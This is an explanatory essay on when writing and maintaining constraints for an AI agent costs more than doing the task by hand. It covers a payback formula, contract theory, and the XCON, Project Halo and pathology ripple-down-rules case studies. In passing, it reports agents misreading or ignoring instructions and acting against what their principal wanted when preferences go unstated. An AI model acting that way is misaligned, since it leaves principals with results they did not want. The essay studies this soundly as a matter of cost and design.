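# When constraining an AI agent costs more than doing the task yourself

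## What it costs to constrain an agent, and how to find the break-even point

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to act through tools such as email, files and payments. The person or organization it acts for is its principal, a term from economics and law. Because an agent can delete a folder or spend money, a sensible principal limits what it may do. Somebody has to think of these limits (constraints, or guardrails), write them down, revise them when circumstances change, and review what the agent did. Delegation saves work only if all this takes less time than doing the task would. Economists who study contracts and researchers who study programming were working on versions of this comparison long before today's language models, and much of their work applies to agents.

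Suppose a manager gets twenty meeting requests a month by email and spends four minutes on each, finding a gap in her calendar and writing back. She can keep doing this herself, which takes 80 minutes a month. She can give an agent access to her mailbox and calendar and tell it to handle meeting requests, with no further instructions. Or she can give it the same access and a page of constraints, such as scheduling nothing before nine, keeping Fridays clear unless a client asks, and not sharing details of her other appointments with anyone outside the company.

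Delegating without constraints saves writing at the start but adds work later. O'Reilly's *The Right Amount of Spec for Agentic Development* describes how programmers who start with a short prompt then go through rounds of reviewing the output, clarifying their intent and asking for changes, and someone still has to judge whether the result matches the real goal. *AM-Bench* (2026), a study of agents working from incomplete instructions, found that unclear constraints weaken compliance and that agents seldom ask for clarification when the missing information is a constraint. It advises users to decide before handing over the task which data the agent may access, which operations it may perform and which changes need approval.

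Delegating with constraints has its own costs. She first has to write the rules, and most of that work is thinking. *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 2008) points out that working through contingencies and their implications takes effort even before anyone drafts a word. Upkeep is the time she spends changing the rules later, such as when she moves to another team or starts a course on Tuesdays. The specification cost is the sum of writing, upkeep and the work of applying the rules. She also has to check results, because stating her preferences clearly doesn't guarantee that the agent followed them. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues) treats this as a separate problem from stating preferences, since an agent may misread or ignore its instructions. Some errors will get past both the rules and the checking.

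A principal can constrain an agent with a standing rule, set in advance, that allows, forbids or sends back for approval a whole kind of action ("decline anything before nine"). She can also use approval prompts, which let her allow or deny a single action before it runs ("accept lunch on the 14th?"). A standing rule takes time to set up but very little time on each use. Approval prompts need almost no setup, but she spends a little time on each one, so those minutes count as checking time.

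### The payback formula

With everything in minutes, six quantities are enough. The values here are invented for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| n | requests a month | 20 |
| t | time per request by hand | 4 |
| c | checking time per request | 1 |
| e | expected loss from errors per request | 0.6 |
| W | time to write the constraints, once | 180 |
| U | upkeep a month | 20 |

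The 0.6 could stand for one botched booking in fifty, each costing half an hour of apologies and rescheduling. Every request she hands over then saves t − c − e = 2.4 minutes. Twenty of them save 48 minutes a month, upkeep takes back 20, and the remaining 28 go towards the three hours she spent writing:

payback in months = W / (n(t − c − e) − U) = 180 / 28 ≈ 6.4

If the denominator is zero or negative, delegation never breaks even. At eight requests a month, for example, delegating saves her 19.2 minutes but upkeep takes 20, so she loses 0.8 minutes a month on top of the three hours.

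The break-even volume is the number of tasks at which the work saved equals the work of writing and maintaining the specification. Covering upkeep alone takes U / (t − c − e), or 8.3 requests a month. At nine requests a month, recovering the work of writing the specification would take over nine years. To recover it within one year, she needs (W/12 + U) / (t − c − e), or 14.6, which rounds up to fifteen requests a month.

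Writing time can't by itself prevent you from breaking even, but checking time and upkeep can. Doubling the writing time to six hours doubles the time to break even to about 13 months, which is annoying but tolerable. Doubling the checking time from one minute to two extends it to 22.5 months, and at 2.4 minutes the saving disappears. Upkeep of 40 minutes a month also extends it to 22.5 months, and at 48 minutes there is no saving. Checking and upkeep are easier to overlook than writing because they happen in small pieces.

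The formula compares constrained delegation with doing the work by hand, but sometimes the alternative to beat is the agent with no constraints. Suppose that without rules one request in twenty goes wrong and wastes 50 minutes, an expected loss of 2.5 minutes a request, and that checking still takes a minute. Each request still saves half a minute, so the manager gains 10 minutes a month from the first day. Constrained delegation gains 28 minutes a month but starts 180 behind, so it overtakes the unconstrained agent only after ten months. At eight requests a month it never does, and the unconstrained agent, which saves 4 minutes a month, is her best option. This holds only if mistakes waste fairly little time. Once the expected loss without rules passes 3 minutes a request, unconstrained delegation is worse than doing the work by hand at any volume.

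An average can also hide how bad the worst errors are, which is what she cares about most. An error that happens once in fifty requests and wastes half an hour has the same expected loss as one that happens once in ten thousand and wastes a hundred hours, but most people would not treat the two alike. At twenty requests a month, she would wait more than forty years on average to see the larger error, so she can't learn from her own experience whether the risk exists.

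The agent's price doesn't appear in the formula, so even a free agent can fail the test. In *Useful Outsourcing Is Hard*, the writer Gwern asks whether you could usefully hand the task to a capable human who worked for nothing, knew nothing of your context and dealt with you only by email. If explaining the job and fixing the result would take longer than doing it yourself, the helper's intelligence isn't the obstacle. Gwern's example is a short essay about why cats bite. The language models of the time knew all the relevant facts, but making their drafts usable would have taken more time than they saved. Gwern also thought the same models could probably have written the essay with access to the author's notes and a reorganized workflow. In the formula's terms, a large enough W would probably have made c small enough.

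### Whether one more rule is worth having

The payback formula applies to the whole page of constraints. A single rule is worth including if it saves more time than it takes. The time it saves each month is n, times the share of requests that the agent would get wrong without the rule, times the minutes lost to each such error. The time it takes each month is its upkeep, plus its writing time spread over the months it stays in use, plus any time lost when it blocks something the principal would have wanted.

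Suppose a scheduling agent handles 20 requests a month. The rule "nothing before nine" takes perhaps five minutes to think through and one minute a month to maintain, which averages about 1.4 minutes a month over its first year. If one request in 40 would otherwise end in an early booking that takes 15 minutes to undo, the rule saves 7.5 minutes a month and is worth keeping. The rule "decline recruiters, except former colleagues" takes 15 minutes to write and four minutes a month to keep the list of colleagues current, which averages more than five minutes a month over the first year. If the case comes up once in 200 requests and wastes ten minutes each time, the rule saves only one minute a month.

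A set of rules can save time overall despite containing rules like that one, or lose time overall because of them. With eight requests a month, dropping the recruiter rule saves 4 minutes of upkeep and adds 0.4 minutes of errors, which turns a monthly loss of 0.8 minutes into a gain of 2.8 minutes. The setup time, which would never have been recovered, is now recovered in just under five years. That is still too long for most purposes, but dropping the rule helps and takes no extra work.

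People who draft contracts may reason the same way about unlikely events, which is one explanation for why so few contracts in force in 2020 had a pandemic clause. The test gives a different result when the agent cannot undo its action. A mistaken entry in her own calendar takes seconds to remove, but an email that tells a client about another client's meeting can't be unsent, so a rule against it can be worth having even if the case is very rare.

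### Attention as an investment

Weighing setup effort against later savings has a clear precedent in research on programming by ordinary users. Alan Blackwell's *First Steps in Programming* (2002) argued that anyone who sets a video recorder or defines a paragraph style is programming, because they specify behaviour for a future situation that they cannot see. Whether they bother depends on what Blackwell calls attention investment, where attention means concentration over time. Doing the job by hand takes attention, and so does writing a program, but the program may save attention later. The risk is that it saves none or makes extra work. Blackwell notes the irony that writing the program can take more effort than the manual job it replaces.

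To test the model, Blackwell simulated a person correcting a repeated spelling error. The simulated user can go through the document by hand, which is slow but safe, or set up a search-and-replace, which is fast but may change words it shouldn't. The user doesn't know at first how often the error occurs, so they begin by using some attention to scan the text and check the scrollbar to judge its length. If the document is short, they may choose the manual method before considering anything else. People make the same calculation when they stay up late to press "record" because they don't trust the timer or can't be bothered to learn it.

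Blackwell's investment corresponds to W, and the pay-off to the time saved per task. The model also includes the effort of deciding, which the payback formula omits. Estimating six quantities for a job worth 80 minutes a month could easily use up a month's savings, so a rough guess is often the rational choice. However, Blackwell's model leaves out money and has no separate term for upkeep. Upkeep matters for a rule about Fridays, which has to stay correct for as long as the agent uses it, but not for a search-and-replace that runs once.

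*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a system-design proposal from Google DeepMind, reaches a similar conclusion about agents. It covers both people who delegate to agents and agents that delegate to other agents. The paper defines delegation overhead as the total cost of negotiating, drawing up the contract and verifying the result, plus the computation that the delegator spends on reasoning about it. Short tasks with little at stake and little uncertainty fall below what the paper calls a complexity floor. The delegator may as well do these tasks directly, because the overhead could exceed their value. The paper also warns that where mistakes have grave consequences, rigorous monitoring may cost so much that a human delegate becomes cheaper.

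They give no figures for the floor and describe it in terms of a single task. A meeting request is so short and low-stakes that it ought to fall below the floor. But it can rise above it if the principal writes the contract once and uses it twenty times a month, because only checking and errors recur with every request. The floor holds at any volume only where t is smaller than c + e, as when looking over the agent's reply takes as long as writing one.

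Both accounts, like the payback formula, assume that delegating to an agent doesn't change which tasks come up. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) drops that assumption. It argues that a principal need not trust an agent on every problem, only in expectation over the problems likely to come up, and that a capable agent will face different problems than its principal would have. An assistant that answers invitations within seconds, at any hour, might well attract more of them. Both n and the time savings given by the formula would then rise, even though the manager would spend more of her week in meetings.

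### Why the instructions are never complete

A second line of work starts from contracts. Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what each party must do in every possible state of the world, and for several decades they have asked why real contracts fall so far short. One answer is that clauses are costly to write. *Costly Contract Contingencies* (Dye, 1985) uses an equilibrium model to study how that cost shapes the contracts that consumers and producers choose. *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2002) derives incompleteness from the cost of describing circumstances and behaviour, and finds that it takes two forms. Discretion means that the contract specifies too little about what the agent should do, as in "handle my meetings sensibly". Rigidity means that the obligation does not vary enough with circumstances, as in "never book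 a Friday", which also rules out meeting a client who is in town only on Friday.

Battigalli and Maggi (2008), in *Costly contracting in a long-term relationship*, added time, and their question is close to the choice between standing rules and approval prompts. The principal can write a contingent clause once ("do this whenever that happens"), or can give a plain instruction and rewrite it each time circumstances change, which they call spot contracting. Let D be the cost of describing the circumstance and A the cost of repeating an instruction. Let p be the probability that the circumstance stays as it is from one period to the next, and δ the discount factor, which partly reflects how likely the relationship is to continue. When p is the same whether or not the circumstance currently holds, the contingent clause is cheaper if

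D / A < δ(1 − p) / (1 − δ)

With δ at 0.95 and a circumstance that changes at random (p = 0.5), the right-hand side is 9.5, so the clause is worth writing even if describing the circumstance costs nine times as much as repeating the instruction. If the circumstance changes one period in twenty, the right-hand side falls to 0.95, and describing the circumstance has to cost less than repeating the instruction once. A standing clause is therefore more worthwhile the longer the relationship lasts and the more often circumstances change. In stable surroundings, case-by-case instructions are the better choice because they seldom need rewriting. The principal can also use an intermediate strategy, enrichment, which starts with the plain instruction and replaces it with a contingent clause the first time circumstances change. Enrichment can be the cheapest strategy when the starting circumstances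 are the more persistent ones. Battigalli and Maggi connect it with supply contracts in the US natural gas industry, many of which gained clauses over the years.

The result about stable surroundings doesn't apply directly to approval prompts. A spot instruction stays in force until something changes, but a prompt appears for every action, even if the last fifty were identical. Prompts therefore impose a greater burden than spot contracting does in the model, which strengthens the case for a standing rule.

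Battigalli and Maggi assume that each circumstance matters for only one action, so ten circumstances need ten clauses. They also consider the kind of cost Dye used, where every overall state of the world needs its own description. Ten yes-or-no circumstances then make 1,024 states, and handling cases as they arise is better than writing everything down. Real preferences about meetings fall between these two cases. An early call from the Singapore office may be fine, except on the day after a flight, and each such interaction adds to W.

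They also assume that the agent does the opposite of what the principal wants in any case the contract doesn't cover. This is a reasonable simplification for a human agent with opposed interests, but it is much too pessimistic for a language model, which will do most of what the manager leaves unwritten anyway (reply politely, avoid booking two meetings at once). A rule therefore helps only in the cases that the agent would otherwise get wrong.

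Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply this literature to AI. They argue that reward functions, the numerical objectives that designers give to learning systems, have gaps for much the same reasons contracts do. Designers cannot think of every contingency. They leave out some because covering them isn't worth the engineering effort, and others because nobody yet knows how to express them in a form the system can learn. Designers may also leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecification is routine and largely unavoidable, and that the useful question is how to design well despite it. People can rely on incomplete contracts because culture and law fill in the missing terms. A contract to deliver peas next Tuesday does not mention hurricanes or rotten peas, but everyone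 knows roughly what it means. If an agent could draw on the same background, W would shrink.

Maskin and Tirole (1999) argued in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* that the cost of describing contingencies need not prevent an optimal contract, provided the parties can assign probabilities to their possible future payoffs, even if they cannot foresee the events behind them. The manager would find this condition hard to meet, because she would need to know how likely a booking is to bother her by a given amount without knowing what kind of booking it would be.

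### Specification hazard

In the classic principal-agent problem, the agent has motives of its own, and the principal tries to write incentives that align them with hers. The manager's scheduling agent, by contrast, may have no interest in filling her Friday but fill it anyway because she never mentioned Fridays. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2026) had people write instructions for negotiating agents. They call the manager's kind of problem specification hazard, the risk that an agent acts against its principal's wishes because the principal could not fully state them. They treat the prompt as an incomplete contract, since nobody can give instructions for every contingency. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) distinguishes a principal's inability to articulate preferences from two other sources of misalignment: a real difference in preferences and technical failures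 such as hallucination.

Specification hazard is the part of e in the payback formula that better instructions can reduce. A misread date also counts toward e, but more detail about Fridays won't prevent it. The manager will find e hard to estimate in advance because, while she can guess how often the agent will misread a date, she can't easily guess how often it will run into a preference she hasn't yet noticed she has.

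The law of agency has long dealt with the same gap among people. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains that the law gives human agents implied authority to do what they reasonably understand the task to require. For example, someone told to send a document by overnight mail may choose the carrier. If the principal set a limit of $100 and the agent spends $150, the agent can owe the extra $50. Riedl and Desai also mention a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. A software agent like that has no money of its own to repay the difference. Unless the company behind the agent agrees to cover the loss, the principal bears it, so the full loss belongs in e.

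## XCON, an expert system whose rules had to be rewritten every year

The manager's page of constraints is short, and the figures for it are invented. In the 1980s, companies wrote thousands of rules for expert systems, programs that imitate the judgement of a human specialist, and some of those companies published how much work the rules took. An expert system stores if-then rules that its builders got from specialists, and a separate program, the inference engine, works out which rules apply to each case. Because the rules have to do the whole job, an expert system needs far more of them than an agent does, but both kinds of rules have to be written and maintained.

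Builders soon found that obtaining the rules was the slow part, which they called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The idea goes back to the work of Edward Feigenbaum. *Expert PC Troubleshooter With Fuzzy-Logic And Self-Learning Support* (2012) credits him and his colleagues at Stanford with the first successful expert system, in the late 1960s. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives two causes for the bottleneck. Experts often could not put into words the tacit knowledge behind their judgements, and when they could, they still had to work at length with a knowledge engineer who turned their explanations into formal rules. An agent that reads plain English removes most of the work of formalizing rules, but it doesn't help experts put their tacit knowledge into words.

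### Configuring a VAX

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American computer maker, let customers choose each part of their machines, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. In December 1978, customers could choose from about 400 parts for its VAX-11/780 computer, and a typical system contained about 90. Some orders combined parts that would not work together, and about a fifth lacked something essential. Employees called technical editors found these faults and worked out where each part should go. Polit recalls in *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside DEC, that this work delayed production and that many attempts to automate it had failed.

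John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then tried an expert system, which he called R1 and DEC called XCON. *The Formative Years*, his 1981 history, translates one of its rules into English. Simplified, the rule is: if you are placing circuit boards, the next board connects terminals and has no panel space yet, and a suitable rack has enough free slots, then check whether the panel has room. The full rule has eight conditions, and it only sends the program on to that check, without placing the board. A typical order took about 1,000 steps.

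McDermott wrote the first 250 rules in about three months, partly from DEC's manuals, and they could configure simple orders. To find the rest he used the same approach as Feigenbaum and other builders. He ran orders through the program, showed the results to DEC's experts and talked through each mistake. One mistake usually produced several rules, because it reminded the expert of related cases. On two subtasks the experts swore that they had already told him everything, and they were wrong. By September 1979 there were 750 rules, so the special situations had needed twice as many as the basic task. (Pathology laboratories later built a cheaper method on the same habit of adding rules case by case.)

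DEC had six experts check the program's work on 50 recent orders. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about one on each of the others, or 58 hours in all. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. The program went into regular use in January 1980, after less than one person-year of work, which is a very small W in the payback formula for a company of DEC's size.

### Keeping the rules current

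From May to the end of 1980, DEC's plants sent in problem reports on about 40% of the orders they processed. Roughly two in five of these reports came from wrong or missing rules, and another two in five from bad data about parts or typing mistakes in the order. In the remaining fifth, XCON had been right and the person reporting the problem was confused. Someone had to investigate these false alarms too, which added to the work of checking. Many people at DEC had expected XCON to get at least 90% of orders right by then. McDermott's explanation was that XCON had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

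New requests added more rules than mistakes did. In July 1980 a plant manager complained that the program filled in the missing parts of incomplete orders, although doing so was one of the main reasons for building it. The plants preferred to assemble what they could and ask the customer about the rest. Nobody had told McDermott this, and accommodating it took about 50 rules. Between June and December the program grew by 350 rules, of which only about 100 filled gaps that the problem reports had exposed.

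McDermott's history covers the growth up to 1980, and Polit gives the count for 1984. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gives the last count.

| Date | Rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | prototype |
| September 1979 | 750 | ready for testing |
| June 1980 | 500 | after a complete rewrite |
| December 1980 | 850 | in use at all of DEC's US assembly plants |
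| 1984 | 2,500 | configures every VAX-11 made in the US |
| 1987 | 6,200 | about half the rules change each year |

Half of 6,200 is 3,100 rules a year, or about twelve every working day. Most of these changes were probably made to keep up with DEC's products rather than to correct errors. DEC estimated that 40 to 50% of the product knowledge in the system changed each year, according to Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*. They built a similar system for telephone equipment at AT&T in the early 1990s, and some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast. They found the timing of the changes harder to manage than the number. A configurator can't handle a new product until it has that product's rules, so the maintainers had to work to the product designers' schedule.

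By the end of 1980, DEC had twelve people supporting XCON, five of whom maintained and extended the rules. DEC was putting about twelve person-years of work each year into a program that had taken less than one person-year to write. Some of that work went into adding features and making the program easier for other departments to use, so the figure overstates maintenance alone. Still, Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

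The group needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before it could maintain the rules alone. Polit explains that most of its members were engineers who knew little about AI, and that none of them knew the language McDermott had used. McDermott estimates that each person took about three months to become proficient in it. DEC had to repeat the process for XSEL, a related program for sales staff, because XCON's maintainers had no time for a second system. It then set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, so each new maintainer took about a year to train, which a count of rule changes doesn't include.

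### Why changing one rule affects others

McDermott wrote the rules in a language called OPS. At every step, OPS compares all the rules with the program's current data about the order, picks one that fits and applies it. That changes the data, so a different set of rules may fit at the next step. If two rules fit and one is a more specific version of the other, OPS picks the more specific one. The person who writes a rule doesn't state when it should run, because that depends on all the other rules.

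Suppose the program has a general rule that places any disk drive and records how much power it draws. An engineer adds a rule for one new drive that has to go on the bottom shelf. The new rule is more specific, so it runs first and marks the drive as placed, and the general rule no longer applies to that drive. If the engineer forgot to make the new rule record the power, a third rule, which adds up the power for the whole cabinet, gets the wrong total. Nobody has changed the general rule or the third one, and each of the three looks fine by itself.

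In 1981 McDermott saw the independence of the rules as a strength. He had added major features with virtually no change to existing rules. But he had also noticed that adding rules piecemeal left duplicates and roundabout solutions, which made the program harder for people to follow. He and three colleagues had rewritten it in 1980. The rewrite took four person-months, longer than he had expected, and removed a third of the rules even though the new version could do more. He thought the program would probably need another rewrite.

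He was right. By 1987 XCON still performed satisfactorily, but Soloway and colleagues reported that it was getting harder to change. The number of rules had grown about sevenfold since the end of 1980, and the number of pairs that could in principle interfere with each other had grown more than fiftyfold. Actual conflicts surely grew less, since McDermott had grouped the rules by subtask, but a maintainer still had to know which pairs mattered.

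DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, to make maintenance easier, and began writing XCON's successor in it. Wright and colleagues report that, as part of this effort, DEC divided the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialize, because the product range had become too complex for any one person to maintain. Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME while DEC was still writing the new version, so they judged its potential and did not measure how much upkeep it saved. RIME could make each change easier, but it could do little about the number of changes, because DEC kept bringing out new products.

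### Orders and savings

By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95 to 98%, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a page of lecture notes that puts the savings at $25 million a year. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* gives the same amount. Neither cites a source at DEC or shows a calculation. Other accounts put the savings at $40 million. *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, a retrospective by DEC's own team, covers several configuration systems built over a decade. The higher figure may include all of them, but this is a guess. The savings supposedly came from faster assembly, more satisfied customers and fewer free parts to make up for technicians' mistakes. Customer satisfaction is hard to price, so both figures are best read as rough estimates.

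Even the lower savings estimate, $25 million a year, would cover a lot of upkeep. It comes to about $8,000 for each of the 3,100 changed rules. If the support group had grown in proportion to the rules, from twelve people at 850 rules, it would have had about 88 people at 6,200. At an assumed $100,000 a person, they would have cost $8.8 million a year, or about a third of the savings. It isn't clear whether the $25 million already allows for upkeep. If it doesn't, DEC would still have come out ahead with half as many orders.

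The 80,000 orders average roughly 12,000 a year, and on these assumptions the break-even volume is about 4,000. A manufacturer with an equally varied and fast-changing catalogue but only 2,000 orders a year would have needed nearly as many rule changes. It would have lost money on them and done better to keep its technical editors.

An expert system can be worth building even at low volume if its rules are few and stable. *Conducting Feasibility Studies for Knowledge Based Systems* (2018) reports the costs and savings of a much smaller system than XCON, which diagnosed faults in a coating plant at the British computer company ICL. It cost £30,000 to build, including six months of work, and about £5,000 a year to maintain, at one to three days a month. It raised the plant's uptime from 92.5% to 95%, which was worth £100,000 a year. The plant's expert also got far fewer calls, which saved another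 £40,000.

The payback formula gives 30 / (140 − 5) of a year, or less than three months. Even without the reduced downtime, it would have been about ten months. Yearly upkeep was a sixth of the cost of building the system, whereas XCON's support group put in more than twelve times the original effort every year. The most likely reason is that a single plant changes much less from year to year than DEC's catalogue did.

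### Why most expert systems fell out of use

XCON made money by every available estimate, despite its 3,100 changes a year and its rewrites. It therefore only partly fits the common account of expert systems, in which the rules became too expensive to maintain. Software Memories' *AI memories*, for example, lists the difficulty of debugging and maintaining a collection of rules among the technological reasons the industry failed.

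In 1995 Gill published a telephone survey of what had happened to the first wave of commercial expert systems, using a catalogue compiled in 1987. By 1992 most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive. Many of the others were short-lived mainly because of management problems, not because they failed to meet technical or economic goals. Users didn't accept the system, the developers left, the company's priorities changed, or the move from development to maintenance went badly.

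This is evidence against the simplest version of the story, in which the costs of the rules outgrew their benefits. It doesn't rule out upkeep as a cause, though, because two of Gill's causes, the loss of developers and the troubled passage to maintenance, concern whether anyone was left to do it. The payback formula includes the cost of upkeep but assumes that somebody will do the work. DEC had a year of help with its own transition from the university that had written the program, and a company without such a partner could easily have given up on a system worth keeping. The survey may also understate how many systems never paid for themselves, because a catalogue from 1987 would have missed most of those that had already failed.

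The manager with the scheduling agent is her own developer and maintainer, so she can't lose either to a competitor. But if she gets too busy to update the page, the agent will keep following last year's rules.

### The price of writing down a textbook

DEC's figures mix the cost of writing rules with the cost of changing them. Project Halo, which Paul Allen's company Vulcan began in 2002, comes close to isolating the cost of writing them. Vulcan paid three teams to spend up to four months turning 70 pages of a college chemistry textbook into formal knowledge that a program could use to answer exam questions the teams had not seen. UT-Austin's *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems* reports that the system its researchers worked on scored a 3 on the Advanced Placement exam's scale, enough for credit at some good universities. Each team's work cost about $10,000 a page, or $700,000 for the 70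 pages.

Introductory chemistry hardly changes, so there was almost no upkeep. The facts were already in print, so nobody had to draw tacit knowledge out of an expert. Most of the $10,000 must have gone on translating English into logic, with some spent on making the programs explain their answers. Users of today's agents mostly avoid the expense of translation because they can write instructions in plain English, such as "keep Fridays clear unless a client asks".

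The second phase tried to do without the knowledge engineers. *Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010) describes AURA, a system that let biologists, chemists and physicists enter the knowledge themselves after 20 hours of training. The biology test covered 44 pages. The evaluators scored the results on 50 new questions, chosen to suit AURA's capabilities.

| Who entered the knowledge | Hours | Correct answers |
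|---|---|---|
| Biologist with long experience of AURA | 120 | 60% |
| Biologist with long experience of AURA | 600 | 76% |
| Newly trained biologist | 120 | 21% |
| Newly trained biologist | 300 | 60% |

The experienced user reached 60% after 120 hours of work, and another 480 hours would have added only 16 points. The newcomer's extra 180 hours helped much more, partly because she was still learning how to use the system. On the full set of new questions, which included those AURA handled badly, even the 600-hour version got only 47% right. People find it hard to write rules for questions they haven't seen, even when the answers are all in a book in front of them.

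Some accounts put the later cost of encoding a page at $100, a hundredth of the original figure. The first version took 120 hours for 44 pages, or 2.7 hours a page, so $100 would have paid an experienced biologist about $37 an hour, which is plausible. The better version took 600 hours, at which $100 a page would have paid about $7 an hour. The $100 could therefore cover the labour of a first version by someone who already knew the system well, but not the better version or the years of work spent building AURA.

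## Pathology laboratories that add a rule only when a case goes wrong

Researchers in Sydney developed a method called ripple-down rules in the late 1980s. The expert uses the system on real cases from early on and adds a rule only when it gets one wrong, whereas the biologists in Project Halo had to write rules for exam questions they hadn't seen. Chemical pathologists, the doctors who interpret blood tests and similar results, have used the method since the early 1990s, and their software has logged how long they spend adding rules.

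The method grew out of the difficulty of maintaining an early expert system that added comments to thyroid test results. Paul Compton, who looked after the system, recalls in *Situated cognition and knowledge acquisition research* (Compton, 2013) that its accuracy rose from 96% to 99.7% in four years while its knowledge base doubled in size. The last 3.7 points took about as much knowledge as the first 96. Compton also noticed that the doctors gave reasons why a conclusion was right, which varied with the context, but never described how they had reached it. A doctor can usually say why one patient's results mean something different from another's, even if they struggle to state a general rule about thyroid disease.

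### How a correction becomes a rule

Suppose a new system has only a default rule, which leaves every report without a comment. It then receives two cholesterol reports. Report A is invented, and report B comes from *Ripple Down Rules*, a set of lecture slides from the University of New South Wales.

| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol (normal is below 5.5) | 7.1 | 7.3 |
| Previous cholesterol | none on file | 6.5 |
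| Cholesterol-lowering drug | none | Zocor, 20 mg |

The system leaves report A blank. The pathologist rejects that, writes a comment suggesting treatment, and selects "cholesterol above 5.5" as the reason. The comment and the reason become rule 1, and the system stores a copy of report A as the rule's cornerstone case.

Rule 1 also applies to report B, so the system suggests treatment for a patient who is already getting it. The pathologist rejects the comment and writes a better one. The system shows what distinguishes report B from report A, and the pathologist selects "takes Zocor". The system adds the new rule as an exception to rule 1:

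```
Default: no comment
   Rule 1: if cholesterol is above 5.5,
           "Raised cholesterol. Consider treatment."        [report A]
      Rule 2, exception to rule 1: if the patient takes Zocor,
           "Still raised on Zocor. Consider a higher dose." [report B]
```

Rule 2 mentions only Zocor, but the system tries it only on reports that satisfy rule 1. A report for a patient on Zocor with a cholesterol of 4.9 doesn't satisfy rule 1, so it correctly gets no comment. The pathologist didn't have to think of that case when writing rule 2. If the system had wrongly left a report blank, the new rule would have become an alternative to rule 1 instead of an exception to it.

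The cornerstone case matters when the pathologist picks a bad reason. Suppose she had selected "cholesterol above 6" for rule 2. Report A satisfies that too, so its comment would have changed to advice about a drug the patient doesn't take. Checking the new rule against the stored case reveals this, and she has to choose a feature that report A lacks. "Cholesterol above 7.2" would pass the check, although it makes no medical sense as a reason to mention Zocor. The check protects earlier decisions but doesn't ensure that a new rule is good.

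In the laboratories' rule tree, a new rule can affect only the cases that reach its place, whereas in XCON it could affect when other rules ran. Richards (2009) explains in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* that in the purer versions nobody deletes or changes a rule. Mistaken rules get exceptions instead, so the tree accumulates clutter. In practice the corrections usually go only two or three rules deep.

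The earliest version allowed one conclusion per report, so a patient with both high cholesterol and a thyroid problem needed a rule with a combined comment. Later versions follow every branch that applies and can give several comments. That makes the safety check harder, because a new rule may catch many stored cases. Kang, Preston and Compton describe the solution in *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*. The expert picks a feature that separates the new case from one stored case, and the system drops from the check every stored case that this feature excludes. The expert repeats this with the remaining cases, one at a time, until the new rule catches none of them wrongly.

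Kang and colleagues tested this method on chess positions, thyroid cases and tic-tac-toe, using programs as simulated experts. Simulated experts that chose relevant features made about as many errors as a machine-learning program trained on the same cases, while one that chose features at random made more. With this method, the expert doesn't have to state general rules but still has to know which differences matter.

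### PEIRS

The first such system in routine use was PEIRS (Pathology Expert Interpretative Reporting System), at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney. Before PEIRS, the laboratory could automate only very generic comments, such as a note that a value was out of range. A pathologist had to write more specific comments or choose them from a list. During nine months of operation, the PEIRS team created over 950 rules, or about five every working day. A staff pathologist did all the maintenance as part of his routine duties, without programming skills or extra staff.

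*Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book on the method, reports that PEIRS grew to about 2,000 rules, of which its builders had written about 200 before it went into routine use. The laboratory issued about 500 reports a day, and about 100 of them carried comments, which a pathologist checked. PEIRS went out of use after about four years because the hospital installed a new information system that couldn't send it cases or receive its comments. Many of the expert systems in Gill's survey also went out of use for reasons that had little to do with their rules.

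### What the laboratory logs measure

Members of the PEIRS group and their associates founded Pacific Knowledge Systems, which sells the method to laboratories. Its software logs what users do. The University of New South Wales slides summarize seven of the 20 knowledge bases that pathologists built at a very large private practice with laboratories across Australia and in Asia. The seven had interpreted 6,302,456 cases. The pathologists had added 16,558 rules, or one for every 380 cases. This took them 353 hours, which is 77 seconds a rule and 0.2 seconds a case.

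Adding rules doesn't seem to get slower as a system grows. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (Compton, Peters and colleagues, 2011) found in the company's logs that experts kept adding rules quickly for years, whatever the size or age of the knowledge base. One system in the appendix reached 3,000 rules over eight years. Its users spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about ten hours or less in each later year, which comes to at most about 98 hours, or two minutes a rule. These figures come from people with a stake in the method, and Compton has a small shareholding in the company, but logs are better evidence than recollections.

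The error rates are harder to interpret because they appear on the slides as "0.2% (1.3%)", with a question mark after the word "Error" and no definition of either number. The 0.2% is close to the number of rules divided by the number of cases, 0.26%. Since some cases need more than one rule, 0.2% is probably the share of all cases that a pathologist corrected. The 1.3% may be the share of checked cases that a pathologist corrected. If so, pathologists checked about 15% of the reports, which would fit the company's later figure that over 80% of its customers' reports go out without human validation.

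This reading is a guess. If it's right, neither number measures accuracy, because a wrong comment counts as correct when nobody notices it. To find the true error rate, somebody would have to recheck a random sample of reports, including ones that nobody saw before they went out.

### Is it really 30 times faster?

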